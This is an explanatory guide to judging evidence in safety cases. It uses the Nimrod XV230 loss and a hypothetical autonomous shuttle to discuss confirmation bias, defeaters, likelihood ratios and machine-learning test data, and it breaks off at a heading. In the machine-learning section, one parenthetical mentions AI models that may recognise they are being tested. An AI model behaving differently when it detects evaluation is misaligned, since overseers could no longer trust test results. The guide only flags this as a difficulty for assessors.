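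The choice of which tests to report can also bias a safety case. The shuttle's safety case cites 600 track tests without a failure. Suppose the test reports are numbered up to 634. The missing 34 may be rehearsals or runs interrupted by rain, but may also include the hardest scenarios, which the engineers put aside until the software improved. Gaps in the numbering are the obvious sign of omitted tests. Another is a track booking much longer than the reported tests would need.

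Suppose the shuttle hit the dummy in 3 of those 34 runs, and the engineers relabelled these as set-up errors because the cable pulling the dummy had jammed. Counting those 3 runs, the record is 3 failures in 603 tests, or about 1 in 200, instead of none in 600. The engineers may be right about the cable, but cables also jam in runs that end well. Nobody looked for set-up errors among the 600 passes, and that is the sign of bias.

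Hazards left open are easier to find because the developer keeps a hazard log, which records what could cause harm, the measures against it and the status of each entry. Kelly warns about safety cases in which the developer claims to have acceptably mitigated all identified hazards and simply refers the reader to the log, when the real position is less straightforward. The assessor should count the entries marked "open", add those whose only remedy is "further work" with no owner or date, and compare the total with the claim.

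Authors can also fit a claim to the data. After the two interventions on the road, they might change "fails to yield" to "collides", or limit the claim to encounters in dry weather and daylight. Narrowing a claim is legitimate if the company also narrows the use, for example by keeping the shuttle in the depot when it rains. A claim with the same limits as the test data is a warning sign if the operating manual doesn't include those limits.

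### The loss of Nimrod XV230

The safety case for the Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, had several of these faults. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod known as XV230 refuelled from a tanker over Afghanistan. Two warnings, one of fire and one of smoke or hydraulic mist, went off within 90 seconds of the end of refuelling. The crew turned towards Kandahar, but six minutes after the first warning a Harrier pilot saw the aircraft explode (Haddon-Cave, 2013, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*). All 14 people on board died. The fire had started in a part of the lower fuselage that nobody on board could reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

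Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, investigated for two years at the Defence Secretary's request and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. He concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a hot-air duct. The makers had fitted the duct in about 1969, and modifications in about 1979 and 1989 added to the danger.

The safety case was the best chance to notice this. It took from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the Review in *Normalisation of Deviance* (London Review of Books). BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and a Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230* reproduces the executive summary, in which Haddon-Cave says it was widely assumed that the Nimrod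 was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. He found that the safety case became a paperwork exercise as a result.

The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, guidance from Britain's Military Aviation Authority, lists specific errors. The facts that contradicted the safety case were available from the aircraft or its service history.

| What the safety case stated or left out | What the aircraft and its records showed |
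|---|---|
| Insulation kept the surface of the hot ducts cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, some parts of the ducts had none, and some of it was in poor condition |
| A leak from a fuel coupling was improbable, at once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988 and about once a fortnight on operational aircraft by 2006 |
| The authors missed the danger from a valve just forward of the bay where the fire started | During earlier refuelling, fuel had come out of this valve, run back along the fuselage and re-entered it |

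Maintenance crews could have corrected the figure for leaks. But nobody at RAF Kinloss, where the fleet was based, helped to write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed. In November 2004, four months before work on the safety case ended, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". Hazard H73, the fire risk from the hot duct, was both. Haddon-Cave found that at handover meetings in 2004 the company gave the impression that it had finished the task and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open or unclassified, which goes beyond confirmation bias. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems acknowledged failings in applying its internal procedures, accepted full responsibility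 for them and apologised.

A careful reader of BAE's reports would have noticed the open hazards. The ministry's project team delegated the task to a relatively junior person, did not read the reports carefully, and signed them off. It then graded H73 as "tolerable". Army Technology reports that the team's leader later said an explosion in that bay should have had a higher grade than "improbable", which would have led to further action. The team worked under heavy financial pressure. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, a chapter of the Review, describes a goal of cutting the output costs of the ministry's logistics organisation by 20% over the same years.

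QinetiQ should have caught what the other two missed. It never clarified its role as independent adviser, and it sent someone inadequately briefed to the critical handover meeting. It then signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports, so its signature gave the project team no independent check.

Haddon-Cave made 84 recommendations, almost all of which the government accepted. He wanted the ministry to replace safety cases with "Risk Cases", to remind authors to manage risk instead of assuming safety. Each type of aircraft would have one concise case, backed by a single risk register. The services and their regulator would write the case themselves, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also proposed a more modest definition, "reasonable confirmation" that risks are as low as reasonably practicable. But the Military Aviation Authority's manual still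 uses "safety case" and defines it as a compelling case that a system is safe.

Bringing the work in-house would have given the people writing the safety case better information about leaks, but it's a weaker remedy for bias. The team that graded H73 as tolerable was already in-house, and the belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway was widespread among those involved. Because the Review investigated one accident, it cannot show how many safety cases have the same faults, but there is some reason to think the problem was wider. Haddon-Cave cites Lord Cullen's earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, in which a former railway inspector testified that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation includes an appendix on the Nimrod shortcomings in its guide for inspectors.

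### Do safety cases invite this bias?

Careless people wrote and checked the Nimrod safety case, so its failure doesn't show whether the format itself is partly to blame. The format's best-known critic is Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT. According to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, she thinks safety cases encourage confirmation bias because their authors presume the system is safe enough and then look for support. They often start after the design is complete, when their findings can no longer influence it and the pressure to show it is safe is greatest. The safety case may then do little more than satisfy a requirement.

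Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, reply that some objections rest on false premises, such as the idea that developers only ever write safety cases at the end, but they accept that the risk of confirmation bias is a credible criticism. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Richard Hawkins offers a method intended to counter it. In his example of an insulin pump, he starts with the top claim, that the pump is adequately safe for routine use, and treats it as a proposal still to be tested. He divides it into claims about low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. Before dividing these claims further, he looks for challenges to them, and he repeats this at every level.

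The underlying disagreement is about whether people can write "the pump is adequately safe" at the top of a page, work for months to support that claim, and still treat it as an open question. Hawkins's method gives them repeated opportunities to question the claim, but it can't make them want to. An author with a launch date to meet may well choose challenges that are easy to answer.

Neither supporters nor critics of safety cases have much evidence. Habli and colleagues call the evidence for the value of safety cases poor. The main study they discuss relied on a literature review and interviews about people's own experience, and they describe accounts of successful projects as little more than detailed anecdotes. They add that engineers may like safety cases simply because writing one makes the work seem worthwhile. Critics can cite inquiries such as Haddon-Cave's and general psychological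 research on confirmation bias, but neither shows that safety cases produce more bias than the alternatives. An inspector checking a system against a standard can also overlook a failure if they expect the system to comply.

Controlled comparisons are rare because companies seldom publish or share their safety cases, and managers are unlikely to pay to assure the same system twice. Habli and colleagues add that researchers have not established whether most other safety activities are effective either. They propose observing how engineers actually use safety cases, then testing rival explanations of how the work changes what people do.

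Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, ran an experiment to test whether the notation used to write a safety argument influences its structure. He also writes that researchers have shown that producing a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible. Haddon-Cave had a similar worry about Goal Structuring Notation, a common way of drawing safety arguments as diagrams. He warns that because the diagram starts with the goal of showing that the system is safe, it can become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

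Researchers could test Leveson's criticism more directly by giving two groups of engineers the same evidence with the same planted flaws. One group would argue that the system is safe, the other would look for ways it could be unsafe, and the researchers would count the flaws each group found. This would cost far less than duplicating a real project, though people in a short exercise have less at stake than a company's own staff. In the meantime, assessors have enough reason to act, because both sides agree that the bias is a real risk.

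### Searching for defeaters

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim or the support for it. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) distinguish rebutting defeaters, which are evidence against the claim itself, from undercutting defeaters, which show that the support for the claim is inadequate, even if the claim is true. They compare the search for defeaters to the search for hazards. Engineers already look systematically for ways a system could cause harm, and they should look for weaknesses in the argument with the same care.

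The searcher examines the argument one step at a time. For each item of evidence, she asks whether she would expect to see the same thing if the claim were false. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a test oracle, the means of deciding whether each test passed, which the developer has validated extensively against the previous version of the system. The searcher would ask whether the requirements have changed since then. If they have, even extensive validation gives no information about how well the oracle judges tests of the new ones.

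When an argument moves from narrower claims to a broader one, the searcher asks what else must be true for the broader claim to hold. For instance, an argument that deals with every hazard on a list also needs evidence that the list is complete. Here are three possible defeaters for the shuttle.

1. *In two of the 3,000 road encounters, the shuttle would have failed to yield if the safety driver had not taken over.* This rebuts the claim. A shuttle that failed once in 10,000 encounters would fail 0.3 times on average in 3,000. The company can try to remove the defeater with the replays that the assessment plan specifies. If it has lost the recording of one encounter, the defeater stands for that one.
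2. *The simulator tells the driving software where each pedestrian is, so the 30,000 simulated encounters cannot reveal a failure to detect one.* This undercuts the simulation evidence. The company could show that the simulator feeds realistic camera images to the software, or it could use these results only to support a narrower claim about braking once the software has detected someone.
3. *Safety drivers take manual control outside the school at busy times, so the 3,000 encounters leave out some of the hardest ones.* This undercuts the road evidence. The vehicle's own record of who was in control, and where, would settle the question. The drivers could probably answer it in a minute.

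A search like this catches an untested assumption in a single step of the argument, such as the one about insulated ducts on the Nimrod. It takes time from people who know the system well, and there is no clear point at which to stop. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that too much caution also does harm, because it leads authors to add evidence "just in case" and can even cause good systems to be rejected.

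The search for defeaters is a formality when authors list only the ones they have already answered. If they close every entry in the register the same week they open it, and no entry has ever led them to change the shuttle or their claims about it, the assessor should run a short search of her own and compare her list with theirs.

### Eliminative argumentation

Eliminative argumentation builds the whole argument around defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim. Confidence in the claim grows only as the people building the case rule these out. They write down the claim, list the ways it could be false, and look for evidence that would exclude each one. They question that evidence in the same way, since a replay or a sensor reading may itself be wrong, and they record the doubts they could not remove.

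This is a good way to avoid being swayed by large amounts of favourable evidence. Another 30,000 simulated encounters would double the largest figure in the shuttle's safety case, but they would not address the second defeater if the simulator still supplies each pedestrian's position. One evening of track tests with dummies in dark coats might do more to address it.

The list of doubts can grow quickly, because each answer raises new ones. Bloomfield and Rushby regard a belief as justified only if its holders have dealt with every doubt they identified and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. They allow residual doubts that people have examined and consciously accepted, but not doubts that nobody has noticed. This standard is demanding, and since no author can prove that the list is complete, it is more useful as a reason to keep looking for doubts than as a requirement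 to mark as met.

Eliminative argumentation becomes less useful when authors start counting the doubts they have eliminated. "We have eliminated 48 of 50 doubts" sounds like 96% confidence, but the remaining two might concern the two interventions. Authors can also improve the ratio by adding trivial doubts they can already answer. An assessor should read the remaining doubts before looking at the count.

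### A countercase for the opposite conclusion

Bloomfield and Rushby use "countercase" for an assurance case that argues for the negation of the top claim. The same approach works for a lower claim. For the shuttle, someone building a countercase would try to show that the vehicle fails to yield in at least 1 in 10,000 encounters, using as evidence the two interventions, the 34 missing track tests, records of late braking and complaints from people who had to jump out of the way.

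A countercase can reveal a danger that is easy to miss in a list of separate doubts. On the Nimrod, someone might have judged a fuel leak, a bare section of duct and a bay without fire suppression each tolerable on its own. A team assigned to argue that the aircraft was unsafe would have had a strong reason to consider the three together.

The method is expensive because it needs a second team with full access to the records, so it makes sense to reserve it for the top claim and the few lower claims whose failure could kill someone. A weak countercase supports the safety case only if capable people tried hard to write a strong one. If the people who wrote the safety case also write the countercase, it easily turns into a straw man. The usual sign is that all the evidence in it already appears in the safety case, along with a response.

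### Scoring insufficiency as well as sufficiency

Reviewers have the same bias as authors. In *Assessing the Overall Sufficiency of Safety Arguments*, Ayoub, Chang and colleagues (2013) describe a reviewer who trusts a developer's reputation and the system's past success, and therefore notices only the facts that support her trust. Telling her to look for faults may create the opposite problem, which they call "negative confirmation bias". They propose that she give each item of evidence two scores, one for her belief that it is sufficient for its claim and one for her belief that it is insufficient. The scores add up to at most 1, and the remainder is her uncertainty.

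In Ayoub and colleagues' example, the reviewer gives 0.5 for sufficiency and 0.2 for insufficiency, which leaves 0.3 undecided. A single score of 0.5 would not distinguish this reviewer from one who gives 0.5 to each side. The first reviewer lacks information, so another test might help her decide, while the second has seen serious evidence in both directions and needs someone to explain the conflict. They also give rules for combining the scores, which belong with the numerical methods in "Judging the case as a whole".

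Giving two scores takes little more time than giving one, but the scores are still personal judgements, and a large safety case may need hundreds of them. The method stops working when reviewers get the second score by subtracting the first from 1, because the uncertainty is then always zero. Asking for one written sentence to support each score makes that shortcut harder.

### A full log of tests

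A log protects against selective reporting only if each run is entered before anyone knows its result. The shuttle company should give each track test a number, a scenario and a software version in advance, and keep the entry even if the engineers abandon the run. Anyone who later reclassifies a failure should sign the change and give a reason. Ideally, someone who has not seen the outcomes would decide whether the set-up was valid for every run, whether it passed or failed. The 34 missing runs would then be in the log, with explanations that the assessor could check.

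This takes some engineering time and a good deal of storage. It may also discourage quick informal experiments, so the company can label runs as exploratory in advance, provided it keeps their results and never later uses the successful ones as evidence.

People can keep a perfect log and still defeat its purpose, for example by rehearsing a test privately and logging it only when they expect to pass. The assessor can compare the log with records that the test team does not control, such as the track's bookings and the shuttle's own data recorder. She should also check that the authors used the log in the safety case. The Nimrod's records of leaking couplings did not help because its safety case gave a far lower leak rate than the records showed.

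### Separate authors and challengers

All of these methods work better when someone other than the author applies them. Kelly observes that a safety case regime needs people who can construct an argument and people who can criticise one, and that organisations often overlook the second skill. Bloomfield and Rushby consider competent, diligent outside reviewers a good defence against confirmation bias, but note that such reviewers usually take part only periodically, and mostly towards the end. The shuttle company therefore needs someone inside the project to challenge the case from the start, as well as an outside assessor.

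The challenger can catch assumptions that the whole team shares, such as the belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway. She needs access to the test log, the right to put an objection on record, and the same protection of job, pay and promotion as an in-house assessor. The author answers the objection, and someone else decides whether the answer is good enough. The company gives up the time of an experienced engineer who could otherwise be improving the shuttle, and has to put up with some friction. Haddon-Cave thinks the friction is worth it. He found a culture at the ministry that rewarded conformity, and he recommends having a "Mr Awkward" at the back of the room.

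After a year or two, the authors may know the challenger's usual objections and have standard answers ready. Rotating the role helps with this. The challenger may also start attending meetings without properly scrutinising the case, as QinetiQ's representatives did. To check for this, a manager can occasionally plant an error in a draft, such as an open hazard marked as closed, and see whether the challenger finds it. The manager must record each planted error and remove it before the draft goes any further.

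## Testing each item of evidence for relevance and directness

The assessor can see what happened in every run from a full test log, but she still has to work out what the results mean for the claim. She should assess each item separately, because four weak items can look strong together. The shuttle's 600 track tests are a good place to start.

### Questions to ask about one item

1. *What exactly does it show?* The company's summary is "no failure". On the track, this meant that the shuttle stopped before it reached a dummy that a cable pulled across its path.
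2. *Which version does it concern?* The assessor compares the software in each test record with the software that will carry passengers, and does the same for the sensors and the brake controller.
3. *Under which conditions?* She notes the light, the weather, the shuttle's speed, and how the dummy moved and what it wore.
4. *Who produced it, and with what tool?* An engineer may have judged each run by eye, or a program may have compared two position readings. Either can be wrong.
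5. *What else must be true for it to support the claim?* The dummy must look like a person to the shuttle's sensors, for instance, and the mix of runs must resemble the encounters on the route.

People often decide too quickly what an item of evidence shows. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Force asked a group of statisticians where to add armour to its aircraft. Planes returning from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. These counts came only from planes that had survived, so they showed where a plane could take damage and still fly home. The higher count for the fuselage was therefore not a reason to armour it, and the statistician Abraham Wald recommended armour where there were no holes.

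Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, use this story to separate a claim about what somebody measured from the claim that is useful for the decision. They recommend writing both into the case, with the inference between them as a separate step. For the track tests, the measured claim is that this software stopped short of the dummy in 600 runs out of 600. The useful claim is the safety case's claim about pedestrians on the route. Writing down both claims makes it much harder to overlook the assumptions about dummies and routes that connect them.

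Equipment versions need checking even when the labels match. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Guidance for Producing SW 01 Safety Arguments for COTS Equipment* (2010), written for British air traffic services that buy off-the-shelf equipment, warns that devices with identical part numbers often contain different software or hardware. A provider that installs several devices must show that they are identical or produce separate evidence for each. A company with six shuttles would need to do the same.

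The wording of the claim also matters, because no test can be relevant to a vague claim. The same guidance rejects a requirement that limits how often radar position data may be "inaccurate", and accepts one that limits how often the position may be wrong by more than 2 but less than 10 nautical miles.

### Relevance, directness and trustworthiness

Relevance is how far the evidence bears on the claim as worded, for the system and conditions the claim covers. Directness is how few assumptions the assessor needs to infer the claim from the evidence. Trustworthiness is how confident the assessor can be that the evidence is an accurate record, produced by competent people with working tools.

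An item of evidence can do well on two of the three criteria, relevance, directness and trustworthiness, and badly on the other. Carefully recorded tests on a dry track have little relevance to a claim about rain. A passenger's complaint that the shuttle nearly hit someone is relevant and direct, but the passenger may have misjudged the distance, so the complaint is not very trustworthy until somebody finds the recording. The brake certificate may be genuine and concern the right controller, but linking it to a claim about a pedestrian in a dark coat takes many assumptions.

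Each weakness has its own remedy. The company can test in the rain, look for the recording, or measure something closer to the claim. Repeating the dry track tests would not fix any of these weaknesses.

In *Software Safety Arguments*, Weaver, McDermid and Kelly distinguish direct evidence, which shows that the software meets a safety goal, from backing evidence, which shows that the direct evidence is sound. They normally expect both kinds for each lowest-level claim. In their example, the direct evidence is an analysis of the longest time a piece of software can take to run, and the backing evidence shows that the analysts were competent and analysed the software the customer received. "Backing" has a narrower meaning here than in Toulmin's account of reasoning.

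The shuttle's track results are direct evidence about whether it stops for the dummy. The backing evidence would include the software records and the calibration of the instrument that measured the stopping distance. Good backing lets the assessor give the 600 results their full weight, but it doesn't add to the number of results.

Weaver and his co-authors add a third kind, reinforcement evidence, such as the service record of existing systems. A developer uses it when the direct evidence falls short of a demanding requirement. An assessor should be wary of it because it depends on the new system behaving like the old ones, which is often in doubt.

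### How the distinctions entered British practice

These distinctions come largely from the University of York. Weaver, McDermid and Kelly were responding to standards that prescribe a set of techniques for each integrity level, and wanted a way to judge evidence that did not depend on how the developer had built the software. They defined relevance as the extent to which evidence "directly addresses" the safety goal, so their term covers both relevance and directness. Separating the two makes it easier to say what is wrong with evidence like the brake certificate, which is relevant but indirect.

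In *Combining Software Evidence* (2005), Weaver, Despotou and colleagues listed what makes evidence trustworthy: few faults in the evidence itself, thorough review, qualified tools and competent people. They also held that some defects make evidence worthless, such as testing the wrong version or using a tool whose faults undermine the result.

Hawkins and Kelly, in *A Framework for Determining the Sufficiency of Software Safety Assurance*, turned these ideas into rules for military suppliers. A large defence project may contain software from many companies. Some companies had declared their software safe without adequate justification, leaving the firm that assembled the system with expensive extra work. Under the framework, more critical software needs more trustworthy evidence. Trustworthiness is judged by how independent and competent the people are, and by the method, level of review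 and tools used. Hawkins and Kelly also list the limits of each type of evidence.

| Type of evidence | Limits given by Hawkins and Kelly | Example for the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | The test cases may not trigger every possible output | No track run had a child step out from behind a parked van |
| Analysis | It depends on an accurate model and correct assumptions about the hardware | The model of the tyres assumes a dry road |
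| Design or code review | It is subjective, hard to repeat and limited to what the documents contain | The reviewers never saw a late change to the camera settings |
| Field experience | It may not have exposed every error, and the setting may differ | Safety drivers took over outside the school at busy times |

For the most critical software, the framework demands "absolute assurance" that the software will always meet its safety requirements. Given the limits in the table, it is hard to see how any of this evidence could provide that. Hawkins and Kelly wrote for Issue 4 of Defence Standard 00-56, which the Ministry of Defence has since revised. Part 1, *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), is Issue 8.

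The Civil Aviation Authority published its software safety objectives for air traffic services, SW 01, in 2002, and they remain in its *CAP 670* (2019). Air traffic services were unsure how to satisfy the objectives, so the guidance on off-the-shelf equipment explains how. It requires providers to examine whether their evidence is suitable, giving "relevant, adequate and credible" as examples of suitability. Providers also earn "assurance points" for different types of evidence. For the less demanding of two classes of equipment, they need 100 points for integrity and another 100 for function.

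A points scheme makes a review predictable, but it fits poorly with Hawkins and Kelly's view, in *A Structured Approach to Selecting and Justifying Software Safety Evidence*, that evidence can be judged only by its ability to address a specific claim. The same kind of test may be strong evidence for one claim and useless for another. The Civil Aviation Authority limits this problem by setting criteria that the evidence must meet and by restricting the scheme to equipment whose safety-related behaviour a provider can fully test, which would exclude the shuttle's perception software.

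### Evidence that separates the claim from a rival

Evidence can be relevant, direct and trustworthy and still be just what one would expect if the claim were false. Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed the Assurance 2.0 method for building assurance cases, therefore ask for evidence that discriminates between a claim and its rivals, especially its negation. Asking how probable the claim is given the evidence isn't enough, because an assessor who was 95% sure of the shuttle before reading the test report and is still 95% sure afterwards has learned nothing from it.

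The likelihood ratio measures how well the evidence discriminates:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence if the claim is true) ÷ P(evidence if the rival is true)

The evidence favours the claim if the ratio is above 1, favours the rival if it is below 1, and does not help to choose between them if it is 1.

Suppose the shuttle fails with probability *p* in each test, and the tests are independent of each other. The probability of no failures in *n* tests is then (1−*p*)^*n*. Take a true rate of 1 in 10,000, at the very edge of the claim, and a rival rate of 1 in 1,000:

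- at 1 in 10,000, the chance of 600 clean tests is 0.9999^600, or about 0.94;
- at 1 in 1,000, it is 0.999^600, or about 0.55.

A shuttle that meets the company's claimed rate is about 1.7 times as likely to pass all 600 tests as one ten times worse, which would still pass them all more often than not. If the assessor considered only these two rates and thought them equally likely beforehand, the tests should raise her confidence in the better one from 50% to 63%.

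A confirmation measure expresses how much the evidence supports a claim, not how probable the claim is. One such measure, which Bloomfield and Rushby trace to Good and Turing's wartime codebreaking, is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. In base 10, a ratio of 1.7 scores 0.23, irrelevant evidence scores zero, and evidence for the rival claim scores below zero.

As defined, Good's measure compares the claim with its negation. For the shuttle, the negation covers every failure rate above 1 in 10,000, so the assessor would first have to decide how likely each of those rates is. She can avoid this by comparing the claim with a single rival rate, but she has to state which one she used. Against a rate of 2 in 10,000, the same 600 tests give a ratio of only 1.06. Against 1 in 100, they give a ratio of about 390, so they are good evidence that the shuttle's failure rate is not as high as 1 in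 100.

For the 3,000 road encounters, the ratio depends on how many of the two interventions count as failures. If neither does, the ratio is about 15 in favour of the claim. If one does, it is 1.5, and if both do, it is 0.15, which favours the rival by nearly 7 to 1. Each failure divides the ratio by about ten because a failure is ten times as likely under the rival. The 34 missing track runs could matter even more. If three of them were real failures, the ratio for the track tests would fall from 1.7 to about 0.0017.

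All these figures depend on the assumptions that the failure rate is the same in every encounter, that the tests resemble encounters on the route, and that every outcome was recorded correctly. They also depend on the runs being independent, which is often the weakest assumption. Suppose the 600 runs were 20 scenarios repeated 30 times each, and a repeat always has the same result as the first run. The company then has 20 independent tests, and the ratio is 1.02.

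Good also showed that evidence which sounds favourable can count against a claim. Imagine that we live in one of two worlds, each with a million other birds. One has 100 ravens, all black, and the other has 1,000 black ravens and one white one. Somebody picks a bird at random and it is a black raven. This is about ten times as likely in the world with the white raven, so it is evidence against "all ravens are black". Similarly, a log of 200 successful emergency stops suggests that the shuttle has good brakes, but it could count against the claim that the shuttle is safe, because a shuttle that detects pedestrians late would make more emergency stops than one that detects them early.

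### When a simulator might hide failures

The 30,000 simulations without a failure seem to settle whether the failure rate is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000. The chance of seeing no failures is about 5 in 100 at the lower rate and about 9 in 100 trillion at the higher rate, which gives a likelihood ratio of roughly 540 billion in favour of the lower rate.

Nobody should believe that figure, because it assumes that the simulator is valid, meaning that the shuttle fails in simulation whenever it would fail on the road. Suppose the company has dealt with the earlier worry about pedestrian positions by showing that its simulator sends camera images to the driving software. The assessor still thinks there is a 5% chance that the simulator hides every failure, whatever the true rate. Then:

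P(no failures) = 0.05 + 0.95 × (1−*p*)^30,000

This gives 0.097 at 1 in 10,000 and 0.050 at 1 in 1,000, so the ratio falls from 540 billion to about 1.9. The ratio can never exceed 20, however many simulations the company runs, because its numerator is at most 1 and its denominator at least 0.05.

| Chance that the simulator hides every failure | Ratio for 30,000 clean runs | Highest possible ratio |
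|---|---|---|
| None | About 540 billion | No limit |
| 1% | 5.9 | 100 |
| 5% | 1.9 | 20 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 5 |

More clean runs can weaken the evidence. With a 5% probability that the simulator hides failures and the same two rates, the ratio peaks at about 11 after some 5,000 runs and then declines. A shuttle with a rate of 1 in 10,000 should fail about three times in 30,000 encounters, so a perfect record is suspicious. If the two rates were equally likely and the only possibilities, that record would raise the probability that the simulator hides failures from 5% to 68%. A much safer shuttle would also explain the record. At a true rate of 1 in a million, the ratio against the same rival is about 19. The assessor can't determine from the simulations alone which explanation is right.

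The calculation assumes that the simulator reproduces either every kind of failure or none, and that the 5% doubt is the same under the claim and the rival. Real simulators are more likely to reproduce some kinds of failure and not others. Suppose the rival is a shuttle that brakes just as well but fails to see one more pedestrian in every 1,000. If the simulator cannot reproduce failures to see people, the likelihood ratio is 1, even after a billion runs.

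The company would therefore do better to gather backing evidence for the simulator. It could recreate the two road interventions and see whether the simulated shuttle also fails to stop. It could also run an old software version known to have hit the dummy on the track, and compare simulated stopping distances with measured ones. One reproduced failure would show that the simulator doesn't miss every failure, though it might still miss other kinds. If the simulator could not reproduce either intervention, a doubt of 5% would be far too small.

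Other models in safety cases need the same scrutiny. *Establishing Confidence in Safety Assessment Evidence* (Sun, 2012) argues that safety cases often rely on complicated safety assessment models as important evidence, but that engineers have too little guidance on how to evaluate them.

### Evidence about machine learning

An assessor of conventional software can often ask why its design should produce safe behaviour. Bloomfield and Rushby note that this may be infeasible for systems that use machine learning, because such systems lack the structure and design that could provide the reasons. The assessor then relies more on measured behaviour, so the questions about each measurement matter more.

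Developers usually test a learned model on held-out data, which they kept out of its training. Suppose the shuttle's perception software detects the pedestrian in 99.5% of 20,000 held-out images. If the company divided its video into training and test images at random, near-identical pictures of the same person may be in both sets, and the test partly measures memory. Separating the data by person, place and day avoids this. The data also stop being held out if engineers use the score again and again to choose between versions. And the conditions still matter, since images from sunny afternoons are poor evidence about November evenings. (Some general-purpose AI models may also recognise that they are in a test, a problem for "How the criteria apply to general-purpose AI models".)

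Someone also had to label the images, perhaps with a tool. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* lists reasons to doubt the output of a tool that searches code for errors: the tool may be unable to detect some errors, people may have used it incorrectly, a human reviewer may have dismissed a real error, or some of the code may never have gone through it. All four apply to labelling. If the labelling tool misses people in dark coats, the labels will omit them, and the test won't count it as an error when the perception software misses them too.

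Even if every label were correct, detecting people in 99.5% of images would not show that the shuttle fails to yield in at most 1 in 10,000 encounters. Suppose the shuttle fails to yield when it misses the same person in five images in a row. If misses were independent, this would happen about 3 times in a trillion. If they cluster, the software might miss one pedestrian in 200 in every image, which would be 50 times the failure rate the claim allows. Because the 99.5% score is consistent with both cases, the company has to count missed people as well as missed images.

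Detection accuracy is a proxy metric, a quantity that is easier to measure than the one in the claim. Another might be the average distance at which the shuttle stops from a pedestrian. The assessor can ask whether a shuttle at the rival rate would produce much the same average. It probably would, because even one failure in 1,000 encounters barely changes the average, so the likelihood ratio would be close to 1. A record of the closest stops would be more useful, since it might contain near misses.

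*Combining Software Evidence* treats test results as worthless if they come from the wrong version, which would rule out reusing an earlier version's results to avoid new tests. That may be too strict for conventional software if the developer can show that a change affects only one part. It is a sensible starting point for a retrained neural network, because retraining can alter many of the network's internal values and change how it responds even to pedestrians unlike those in the new data. The company could run the same 600 track tests on both versions and compare them run by run. Later braking in the new version would be an important warning. But if the new version failed once in 1,000 encounters, it would still have a 55% chance of passing all 600 tests.

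Expert judgement can be evidence too. A specialist might write that people on the route will behave much like the volunteers on the track. The assessor asks what the specialist observed, on which route, and what would change her mind. If she gives good reasons, such as a week of filming at the crossings, the film is better evidence than her opinion. If she has no reasons, the assessor needs to know how often her past predictions were right, and few experts keep such a record.

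### How experts judge evidence

Assessors rely mainly on judgement. Nair, Walkinshaw and colleagues (2014), in *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Assessing Confidence in Safety Evidence*, cite a survey in which expert judgement, usually aided by checklists, was the most common way to assess safety evidence. In their own earlier interviews with safety experts, they found that the process varied substantially between experts and that important assessments often depended on subjective evaluations.

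Experienced experts often formed an overall opinion of the evidence first and connected it to particular factors only when questioned further. These factors included how the evidence was produced, which techniques were used, and who was involved. Their first impressions may have been good, because experience can help people see quickly what matters. But reasons given after a conclusion may also be justifications for it, as in a biased safety case. Interviews can show that experts differ, but they can't show which experts are right.

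Nair and colleagues propose that assessors score each factor separately under two headings, trustworthiness and appropriateness (whether the evidence suits its role in the argument), and say how uncertain they are. They drew the factors from the interviews and from 16 checklists from aerospace, avionics, railways and defence. The checklists contained three factors that were missing from the interviews, which is a good reason to use a written list as well as experience.

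Weighted scores, however, can understate a serious fault. In Nair and colleagues' illustration, tools carry a fifth of the weight for trustworthiness, and trustworthiness carries half of the total, so tools account for only a tenth of the score, even though a faulty tool can make the whole item of evidence worthless. An assessor should reject items with faults of that kind and score only those that remain. Nair and colleagues evaluated their method with the Technology Acceptance Model, which covers whether people find a technology useful and easy to use. That evaluation does not show whether the method makes their judgements more accurate.

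People also confuse the strength of evidence with the probability of a claim. In a standard experiment, 1% of people have a disease, and a test detects every case but gives a false positive for 10% of healthy people. When people are asked how likely it is that someone with a positive result has the disease, their average answer is 85%. The correct answer is about 9%. Bloomfield and Rushby favour the charitable explanation that people are reporting how strongly the result supports the disease, and the likelihood ratio is fairly high, at 10. But an assessor who made this mistake would still give the town a badly wrong figure.

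The assessor can catch some of these errors by asking for the same judgement in two ways. By Bayes' theorem, evidence raises the probability of a claim by a factor equal to the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the overall probability of the evidence. Suppose a colleague says that the track tests raised his confidence in the claim from 50% to 90%, a factor of 1.8. He also says that a clean result was 95% likely if the claim was true and 90% likely overall, a factor of about 1.06. These statements are inconsistent, so she should ask him to explain the difference before she uses either figure.

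## Deciding whether there is enough evidence

Even when every item of evidence is relevant and direct, there may not be enough evidence. The evidence has to cover the hazards and conditions in the claim, there has to be enough of it for the stated failure rate and confidence, and it should come from diverse sources that are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. Meeting one of these requirements doesn't make up for falling short on another. A million daytime encounters, for example, show very little about how the shuttle behaves at night.

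### Coverage of the hazards and conditions

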